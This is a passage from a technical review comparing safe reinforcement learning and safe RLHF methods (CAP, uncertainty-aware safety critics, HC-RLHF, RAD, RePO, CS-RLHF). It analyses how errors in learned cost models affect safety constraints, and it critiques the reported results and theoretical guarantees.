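| Grid 2, worst-case moves | −1,682 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,451 | −1,437 |

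Caution about both reward and cost worked far better than the alternatives in the inventory task, but caution about cost alone worked best in the second grid, where Bossens says avoiding cost was harder than reaching the goal. In the first grid, the agents that prepared at once for the highest cost or the lowest combined score met the cost limit but found no path to the goal, much like a language model that refuses every request.

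Neither study compares using separate worst cases for both reward and cost with using a joint worst case. Mankowitz and colleagues did not test a joint worst case, and Bossens did not combine the two separate ones. In both studies, a single source of error, the environment, affected reward and cost together, whereas in RLHF the two separately trained models can be wrong for different reasons.

### Conservative and Adaptive Penalty

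Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalized only the cost. Their method, CAP, learns a model of the environment, plans with it and requires

average total of (cost + k · u) ≤ limit

where u is the uncertainty about what an action will do. They prove that if u is large enough to cover the model's errors, every plan that meets this stricter limit also meets the true one. For small environments, they derive a u that is large enough with high probability. But it is so large that the problem may have no solution, so in practice they use a smaller u and adjust its weight after each episode:

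k_new = k + α · (measured cost − limit)

The weight never goes below zero. It rises when the agent breaks the limit and falls when the agent is safer than necessary.

In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, CAP came close to the best possible reward and never broke the limit during training. With no penalty (k = 0), agents also came close to the best reward but broke the limit most often. Fixed penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 led to violations and lower rewards. Ma and colleagues suggest that each weight was too weak in some worlds and too strong in others. They also tested CAP on two larger tasks, a simulated running robot with a speed limit and a racing game in which the car must not skid.

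| Task and method | Training steps | Reward | Cost (limit) | Episodes with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 (152) | 1.7 |
| Robot, PPO with a multiplier | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 151 (152) | 108 |
| Racing, CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 (0) | 93 |
| Racing, PPO with a multiplier | 1,000,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 (0) | 101 |

Much of CAP's advantage comes from planning with a learned model, which requires far fewer real steps, so comparing different values of k gives better evidence about the penalty. Agents often broke the limit in both tasks when k was fixed at 0 or 0.1, and often failed to learn the task at all when k was fixed at 10. A 2026 survey, *Towards Safe World Models* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, still lists CAP as its representative work on planning failures that arise without an attacker.

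CAP adjusts k using the true cost, which the environment returns after every episode. RLHF has no such signal. If a developer used the learned cost instead, k would fall whenever the cost model underestimated harm, which is when the penalty matters most. The nearest equivalent would be new human labels on the policy's responses, as in Du and colleagues' algorithm.

The more recent *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost. It uses the penalized cost as an upper bound on the future cost of a known policy, and proves that the agent stays within its safety budget in every episode. The proof assumes well-calibrated uncertainty about the environment, which ensembles of reward models with shared errors do not provide.

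### Uncertain Safety Critic

CAP's weight k is the same for every action at a given time. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Uncertain Safety Critic, which varies the strength of caution from action to action. A safety critic is a network that predicts the future cost of an action. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), training biases these predictions upwards. Bethell and colleagues argue that this often inflates or flattens the predicted costs, so the agent gets little information about which direction is safer.

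Their critic scales the upward pressure by log(1 + u) and doubles it for actions with an above-average predicted cost. The uncertainty u is large for actions unlike those in a batch of past experience, and it has nearly the same form as Zhang and colleagues' estimate for reward models. A further step corrects the most uncertain predictions using more certain predictions for similar actions.

| Task | Reward, conservative critic | Cost, conservative critic | Reward, uncertain critic | Cost, uncertain critic |
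|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.56 | 1.03 | 6.55 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 8.65 | 5.28 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.38 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 6.45 | 6.49 | 7.69 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | −1.53 | 3.91 | 3.92 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.13 | 2.71 | 3.76 | 0.20 |

The new critic had a lower cost in five of the six tasks and a higher reward in four, but most of the differences are small compared with the reported spreads. The paper's headline reduction of about 40% in safety violations is relative to an agent with no safety constraint in CarButton1, where the conservative critic had an even lower cost than the new one.

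In CarGoal2, the error in the slope of the predicted costs was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for an ordinary one and 1.95 for the conservative one. The new critic's targeted caution therefore preserved the differences between actions much better, but the conservative critic still separated safe from unsafe areas best.

For RLHF, the result supports penalties that vary between responses rather than a uniform margin. But these agents observe the true cost of each action they take, so u and the extra caution both shrink as they gather experience. Within a round of RLHF, a policy can produce thousands of copies of a response whose cost is uncertain without reducing that uncertainty.

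### An experiment on both models

A direct test for language models could extend the gold-model design by using one gold model for helpfulness and another for harm. Researchers would train five or more matched pairs of smaller reward and cost models on resampled gold labels. They would then train policies with no penalty, a penalty on the reward only, a penalty on the cost only, separate penalties on both, a joint penalty, and a lower threshold with no penalty.

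The comparison is fair only if all the policies are equally safe. Any cost penalty makes training stricter, so a policy trained with one would look safer even if the ensemble's disagreement were pure noise. Researchers would adjust k or τ until every policy had the same average gold cost, then compare gold helpfulness and how often the policies refuse harmless prompts. If the lower threshold did as well as the penalties, the cost ensemble would not be worth using.

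Re-pairing each reward model with a random cost model would test whether the correlation matters. If the joint penalty still worked equally well, the measured ρ would add nothing. Withholding the harm labels for one harmless topic would show how many extra refusals a gap in the data causes. Each policy would need several training runs, and human raters would have to check a sample of the final responses because the gold models have errors of their own.

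A first version could need little compute. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, under a cost constraint, using a public 7-billion-parameter cost model from the Safe RLHF project. That cost model could serve as the gold model for harm. A policy this small writes poor answers, so a result about refusals would need to be confirmed with a larger one.

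## Other forms of the safety constraint and the errors they cover

Uncertainty penalties change the scores but keep the limit on average cost. Four other methods change the limit or how training enforces it, and one also replaces the cost model. All four rely on a learned cost, so none would detect errors in it, but they differ in how much damage those errors can do.

### A final test that can reject the policy

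High-confidence safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adds a statistical test after training. The developer chooses a threshold τ and an acceptable failure probability δ, then follows four steps:

1. Set aside some of the prompts for the test.
2. On the remaining prompts, train the policy for the highest reward subject to

   average ĉ + K · (standard deviation of ĉ) ≤ τ

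3. Have the policy answer the m test prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute the upper bound

   U = average ĉ + t · s/√m

4. Return the policy if U ≤ τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Here s is the standard deviation of the m scores, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For δ = 0.1 and a large m, t is 1.28. (The printed algorithm compares U with zero, which is correct only if τ is zero.)

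The factor K in the second step makes training stricter than the test. It equals 4t/√B + 2t/√m, where B is the number of responses in a training batch and the 4 and 2 are hand-tuned. With B = 128 and m = 4,000, K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 5 points, training aims for an average cost 2.5 points below the limit, while the test requires a margin of only 0.1 points.

Penalizing the standard deviation also changes how individual responses count. Apart from a constant, the policy update replaces ĉ with

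ĉ + K · (ĉ − average ĉ)²/(2s)

With K = 0.5 and s = 5, a response 10 points above the average counts as 15 points above it, and a response 10 points below counts as 5 points below. Very safe answers therefore still offset harmful ones, but by less.

### What the HC-RLHF theorem covers

The theorem states that the probability of HC-RLHF returning a policy whose average learned cost exceeds τ is at most δ. Such a policy can pass only if U is at or below τ, and therefore below the policy's average learned cost. U falls below that average with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, a reasonable approximation for 4,000 responses.

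The theorem concerns the average of ĉ that infinitely many responses would give, so it covers sampling uncertainty but not model uncertainty. Suppose the cost model scores the policy's responses one point too low, and 4,000 test responses have an average learned cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 5. Then U is −0.4 and the policy passes at τ = 0, although its true average cost is +0.5.

Human labels would make the same kind of test sensitive to errors in the cost model. If people labelled the 4,000 responses and found 100 unsafe, the 90% upper bound on the policy's rate of unsafe responses would be about 2.8%. That bound would hold however wrong the cost model was, though any bias the labellers shared would affect it.

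The probability δ limits how often the whole procedure returns a policy over the limit, not what share of the returned policies are over it. With δ = 0.1, if training always produced a policy over the limit, up to 10% of runs would return one, and every returned policy would be over the limit. The chance of accepting an unsafe policy also grows with repeated attempts, and could reach 65% within ten attempts if a developer retrained after each rejection and tested on fresh prompts.

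The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Suppose a policy has an average cost of −2 on ordinary questions and +6 on attacks, which are prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Its overall average is −1.2 if 10% of prompts are attacks, but +0.4 if 30% are. The paper acknowledges this limitation and leaves changes in the mix of prompts to future work.

HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons between responses. Safe RLHF also uses labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, and these labels make zero the boundary between the two. Without them, an average cost below zero does not necessarily mean that the responses are safe.

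### Results for HC-RLHF

In one experiment, the team ran the procedure 30 times with the small language model Qwen2-1.5B, using 1,000 resampled training examples each time, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. No run returned a policy whose average learned cost was over the limit on a large held-out set. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen only 4% of the time, so the result fits the guarantee. But every policy passed the test, so the experiment didn't show the test rejecting one that was over the limit.

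Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B at thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one run of each method per threshold. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF met only the first three. The extra margin during training could explain this difference even if the test contributed nothing. Safe RLHF might have done as well if it had been trained with thresholds a few points lower than the ones it had to meet.

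The team also had GPT-4o mini compare the two methods' answers to 100 unseen prompts, again using Llama-3.2-3B.

| Quality judged | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | HC-RLHF losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

If the two policies were equally good, a lead this large in either direction would occur about 1% of the time for helpfulness and 6% of the time for harmlessness. Qwen2.5-3B gave similar results, with 57% wins and 29% losses on helpfulness, and 49% wins and 33% losses on harmlessness.

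A stricter limit cannot raise the best KL-penalized reward that a policy can reach, so the gain in helpfulness probably has another source. HC-RLHF's training algorithm, which is simpler than PPO and compares pairs of responses to the same prompt, may have come closer to the best policy.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that limiting average cost gives too little control over rare, severe harm. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the full distribution of the policy's learned costs with that of the reference policy.

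The comparison uses first-order stochastic dominance. Sort each policy's costs from lowest to highest. The reference policy dominates the trained policy if its cost is at least as high at every position. The trained policy is then no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given level of cost. In this example, each policy has four equally likely costs:

| Policy | Sorted costs | Average |
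|---|---|---|
| Reference | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0 |
| P | −9, −7, −2, 6 | −3 |
| Q | −5, −4, −2, −1 | −3 |

A limit on the average cannot distinguish P from Q. The reference policy dominates Q because Q has a lower cost at every position, but it does not dominate P, whose worst cost is 6 instead of 3.

RAD does not require dominance itself. Its constraint is

average over positions of max(reference cost − policy cost, 0) ≥ κ

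where κ is the required improvement. Positions where the policy is worse than the reference policy count as zero. P therefore scores (6 + 6 + 3 + 0)/4 = 3.75 and Q scores (2 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3. At κ = 3.5, the constraint accepts P and rejects Q, even though P has the worse tail.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost falls by at least κ if the policy is nowhere worse than the reference policy. They say that reversals, where the policy is worse than the reference, typically shrink towards zero as training proceeds. However, apart from a small smoothing term, the constraint puts no direct pressure on the positions where reversals occur. A separate limit on reversals would add that pressure.

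Weighting the positions also helps. If all the weight is on the worst quarter of costs, P scores 0 and Q scores 4. A developer can choose the weights to control different measures of risk, such as the average of the worst tenth of costs, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). But this average is hard to estimate during training, because a batch of 64 responses has only six or seven in its worst tenth.

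### What cost errors do to RAD

RAD sorts responses by learned cost. If the cost model gives a severely harmful response a cost of −4, the response ranks among the safer ones, and extra weight on the tail does not apply to it. The tail also tends to include responses whose costs are overestimated. Suppose true costs are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5. The tenth of responses with the highest learned costs then has an average learned cost 1.96 points above the overall average, of which 0.39 points are error.

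Like other constraints set relative to the reference policy, RAD's constraint doesn't change if the same constant is added to every cost. An offset that varies between prompts can still matter, because RAD sorts the responses to all prompts together and the offset affects which responses end up in the tail of the cost distribution.

The other feature comes from an approximation. To estimate how the policy should change, Chittepu and colleagues leave out how densely costs cluster around each position. With equal weights, and a policy that beats the reference policy everywhere, each response then gets a bonus of about

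λ × (share of the policy's responses with a higher learned cost)

The bonus depends on rank and cannot exceed λ. If the cost model underestimates a response's cost by 100 points, the response gets no larger a bonus than if it had ranked safest by a narrow margin. If the learned cost were subtracted from the reward instead, the same error would raise the response's score by 100λ.

### Results for RAD

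Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven choices of weights and compared the resulting policies with a Safe RLHF policy. They set κ to 10 for RAD and τ to −10 for Safe RLHF, because the reference policy's average cost was near zero. As with HC-RLHF, the cost model learned only from comparisons.

The results in the table are averages over three runs. The first results column shows how many responses the learned cost rated safe on familiar kinds of prompt: 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference policy. The other columns come from HarmBench, a public set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, which the team did not use for training. GPT-4o mini judged which answer was less harmful, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

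| Weights | Rated safe by learned cost | RAD less harmful | Safe RLHF less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| Near the 90th percentile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| Worst tenth only (CVaR) | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| Rising, linear | 94% | 34% | 29% |
| Rising, Wang | 96% | 25% | 26% |
| Rising, power | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| Rising, exponential | 96% | 28% | 20% |

Five of the seven versions beat Safe RLHF on HarmBench, but only the power and exponential versions led by clearly more than the variation between runs. Equal weights, which mostly control the average, gave no advantage. These results give some support to the idea that focusing on the tail helps on unfamiliar prompts.

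The learned cost poorly predicted the judge's verdicts. The version with the lowest share of responses rated safe had the highest win rate on HarmBench, and the version with the highest share led by only four points. With three runs per version, some of this could be chance.

The CVaR, linear and 90th-percentile versions did worse than Safe RLHF on learned helpfulness, and the other four were comparable to it. The new method used the simpler training algorithm while Safe RLHF used PPO, as in the HC-RLHF experiments, so the two methods differed in more than the constraint.

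### No credit for very safe answers

RAD pools the costs of all prompts, so a policy can still become more harmful on one prompt if it becomes safer on another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* prevents this kind of trade with its method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO). In the paper's example, the responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. Their average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe.

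RePO replaces each negative cost with zero. The two responses then have costs of 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 violates the limit. An average of numbers that are never negative can be zero only if all of them are zero, so the new limit requires every response to be safe according to the cost model. The policy maximizes

average of [r̂ − λ · max(ĉ, 0)]

with the usual KL penalty. In practice, RePO updates the policy on reward alone for responses with ĉ ≤ 0, and on both scores for the rest.

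The multiplier λ also behaves differently. It rises whenever any response in the batch has a positive cost, and it never falls, because the average can't go below zero. A language model gives almost every response some probability, so with enough training λ will reach its cap, which was 15 in the experiment with Alpaca-7B and 80 with Llama-3.2-3B. Because λ never falls, it can't oscillate, but the effect of false alarms is also permanent. If the cost model keeps giving a false cost of +2 to 5% of the responses from a perfectly safe policy, the average is 0.1, and λ rises by 0.01 per step at the paper's step size of 0.1.

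### How RePO changes the effect of cost errors

When the constraint limits the average cost, cost errors that average zero cancel when training checks the limit. They do not cancel under RePO, which averages max(ĉ, 0), where ĉ is the learned cost, because false alarms add to the violation but missed harms do not subtract from it. For example, if a response has a true cost of −1 and the cost error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the average of max(ĉ, 0) is 0.08 instead of zero.

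RePO removes the reward for extreme underestimates. A harmful response that the cost model scores at −20 gains 20λ points under subtraction, but under RePO it only escapes the penalty. But RePO also treats a response at −0.1 as fully safe, so training doesn't favor a larger margin. If cost errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and true costs near the border are spread evenly, a response with a learned cost of −0.1 has a 42% chance of being unsafe, compared with 2% at −1. Starting the penalty at −1 instead of zero would restore a margin, but it would also penalize more safe responses.

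### Results for RePO

The paper reports five training runs from each of several starting points. When the starting policy already met or nearly met the average limit, training with Safe RLHF still left about a third of the 128 responses in each batch unsafe, while training with RePO left only a few.

Policies trained with RePO also got better learned scores than those trained with Safe RLHF. Starting from Llama-3.2-3B, RePO raised the share of responses rated safe from 42% to 91%, while Safe RLHF raised it to 77%. Average learned helpfulness rose by 0.16 points with RePO and fell by 1.20 with Safe RLHF.

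Both measures come from the cost and reward models used in training. As a check, the team asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of answers to five sets of prompts. The first set came from the Safe RLHF data and the other four from outside it. These are the shares rated safe for the policies based on Alpaca-7B:

| Prompts | Starting policy | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF test set | 48% | 81% | 94% |
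| Physical safety | 16% | 22% | 49% |
| Hateful speech | 20% | 43% | 67% |
| Controversial topics | 20% | 50% | 68% |
| Malicious instructions | 16% | 66% | 85% |

RePO did better than Safe RLHF on every set. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the Safe RLHF policy was that project's public model. But RePO also did better on all five sets with Llama-3.2-3B, where the team trained both policies.

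On the familiar prompts, GPT-4o rated 94% of RePO's responses safe, close to the 96% that the learned cost gives for the full test set. On the outside prompts, RePO's safety rate was much lower, and half its answers about physical safety were unsafe. The team did not use the cost model to grade responses to these prompts because they doubted its accuracy there. Constraining every response therefore works reliably only where the cost model scores individual responses accurately.

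### A new cost model and a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues' Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF) changes both the cost model and the penalty. Their tests on XSTest and on their own prompts had suggested that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words.

Another test used 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, with the new cost model trained on the Safe RLHF training data as well.

| Cost model | Safe responses recognized | Unsafe responses recognized |
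|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 |
| CS-RLHF | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 |

The old model's false alarms therefore appear on familiar data too. They could come from sensitivity to keywords or from a misplaced cutoff. A model that flags every unsafe response and almost every safe one may still rank responses well, in which case moving the cutoff would fix most of the errors without a new model.

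Other results also suggest a problem with the cutoff or scale. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, the public Safe RLHF cost model rated 91% of the public Safe RLHF policy's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 81% of a sample safe, so the cost model was, if anything, too lenient. Its average costs in those experiments ranged from −13.9 to 7.5, but the four example scores that Pandit and colleagues print for the Safe RLHF model are all between 0.68 and 0.84. Pandit and colleagues may have used a different version of the model or rescaled its output.

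The new cost model in the main experiments is a Llama 2 chat model with a classifier on top, trained on 2,500 labelled responses. It outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The labels ignore the user's intentions, so any response with information that could assist misuse counts as unsafe. The model is not trained on comparisons between responses. This avoids conflict between rankings and labels but discards information about severity, so a mildly harmful answer and a catastrophic one can both have a cost close to 1.

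The policy maximizes

average r̂ − λ · max(average ĉ − τ, 0)

with λ fixed at 20. The penalty applies only when the average cost is above the threshold, and λ cannot oscillate because it never changes. Unlike RePO, CS-RLHF takes the average before it replaces negative values with zero, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety on average and not for each response.

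### Evidence for CS-RLHF

To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a policy with each combination of cost model and penalty. Human evaluators and the guard model WildGuard rated the policies' answers to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test of attempts to bypass safety training.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe (human) | Safe and helpful (human) | Safe (WildGuard) |
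|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive λ | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive λ | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Each change helped by itself, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Humans and WildGuard don't share the training cost model's errors, so these results are better evidence than a learned cost would be. However, the benchmark is somewhat familiar, because the team used JailbreakBench as the model for 200 prompts in its own dataset.

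Pandit and colleagues' new cost model succeeded, while Dai and colleagues got weak results from a plain safety classifier. The two teams trained their classifiers on different data, and only Pandit and colleagues focused on attacks and on harmless answers that contain alarming words. This choice of examples may explain their better results more than dropping comparisons does.

In a broader test, human evaluators compared answers to 1,172 prompts. CS-RLHF beat Safe RLHF on harmlessness 677 times and lost 455 times, and on helpfulness it won 602 times and lost 503.

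The same idea can also be used to choose among several finished answers. The penalty then applies to each answer's own cost, so a safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one. In a test on 80 prompts, the researchers generated ten answers to each and used this rule to pick the best. A human expert judged 76 of the 80 chosen answers safe with CS-RLHF and 49 with Safe RLHF.

### Is "certifiable" justified?

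The claim rests on a theorem about the fixed penalty. If every reward is between −R and R and λ ≥ R/ε, the best policy for the penalized objective exceeds the cost limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit.

The proof has a small error. It assumes that the best safe policy has an average reward of at least zero, but the theorem allows rewards as low as −R. Without that assumption, λ has to be at least 2R/ε.

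More seriously, the guarantee rules nothing out at the paper's settings. The training code clips rewards at 50, so with R = 50 and λ = 20, the original theorem allows the average cost to exceed the limit by up to 2.5, and the corrected one by up to 5. Costs between 0 and 1 could not exceed any sensible limit by that much. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 would require λ = 1,000, or 2,000 with the correction, yet the team found that λ = 30 already reduced helpfulness considerably. They say they use a moderate λ in practice and do not use R to choose it.

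The thresholds are also in doubt, because the paper lists them as −0.4 and −0.5, and an average of probabilities cannot be negative. If these values are meant literally, the penalty never switches off, and CS-RLHF just subtracts the cost from the reward with λ fixed at 20. If the minus sign is only a convention and the limit is 0.5, a policy could meet the limit even if half its responses had a cost of 1.

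A standard argument better justifies the fixed penalty. If λ is larger than the multiplier that an ideal adaptive method would reach, the best policy is the same under both methods and meets the limit exactly. Developers then don't have to tune an adaptive λ, but the ideal policy is no safer. The gains in the experiment would have to come from imperfect training, or from a penalty that still applied below the limit.

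Even a valid certificate would apply only to the learned cost. Experts checked 898 responses from the CS-RLHF policy that its cost model had rated safe and found 56 (6%) unsafe. Pandit and colleagues also warn that their models may not stay safe as attacks evolve. The experiments support calling the method safer than Safe RLHF on these tests, but "certifiable" is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

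### Which errors each method covers

The table summarizes the methods as their developers trained and tested them.

| Method | Sampling error | Safe answers offsetting unsafe ones | Rare severe harm | Unstable multiplier | Wrong cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF | Covered if prompts stay the same | Slightly reduced | Slightly more weight | Not addressed, but the test can reject a bad result | Not detected |
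| RAD | Not covered | Reduced by weights on the tail, but still possible between prompts | More weight if the developer chooses it | Not addressed | Not detected, but a constant offset cancels and extreme underestimates gain little |
| RePO | Not covered | Prevented when the cost model is right | Counts in proportion to its cost, and nothing offsets it | No oscillation, but λ cannot fall | Not detected, but extreme underestimates gain little |
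| CS-RLHF | Not covered | Still possible in training | No extra weight, because cost cannot exceed 1 | Avoided by fixing λ | Replaced with a new model, whose errors go undetected |
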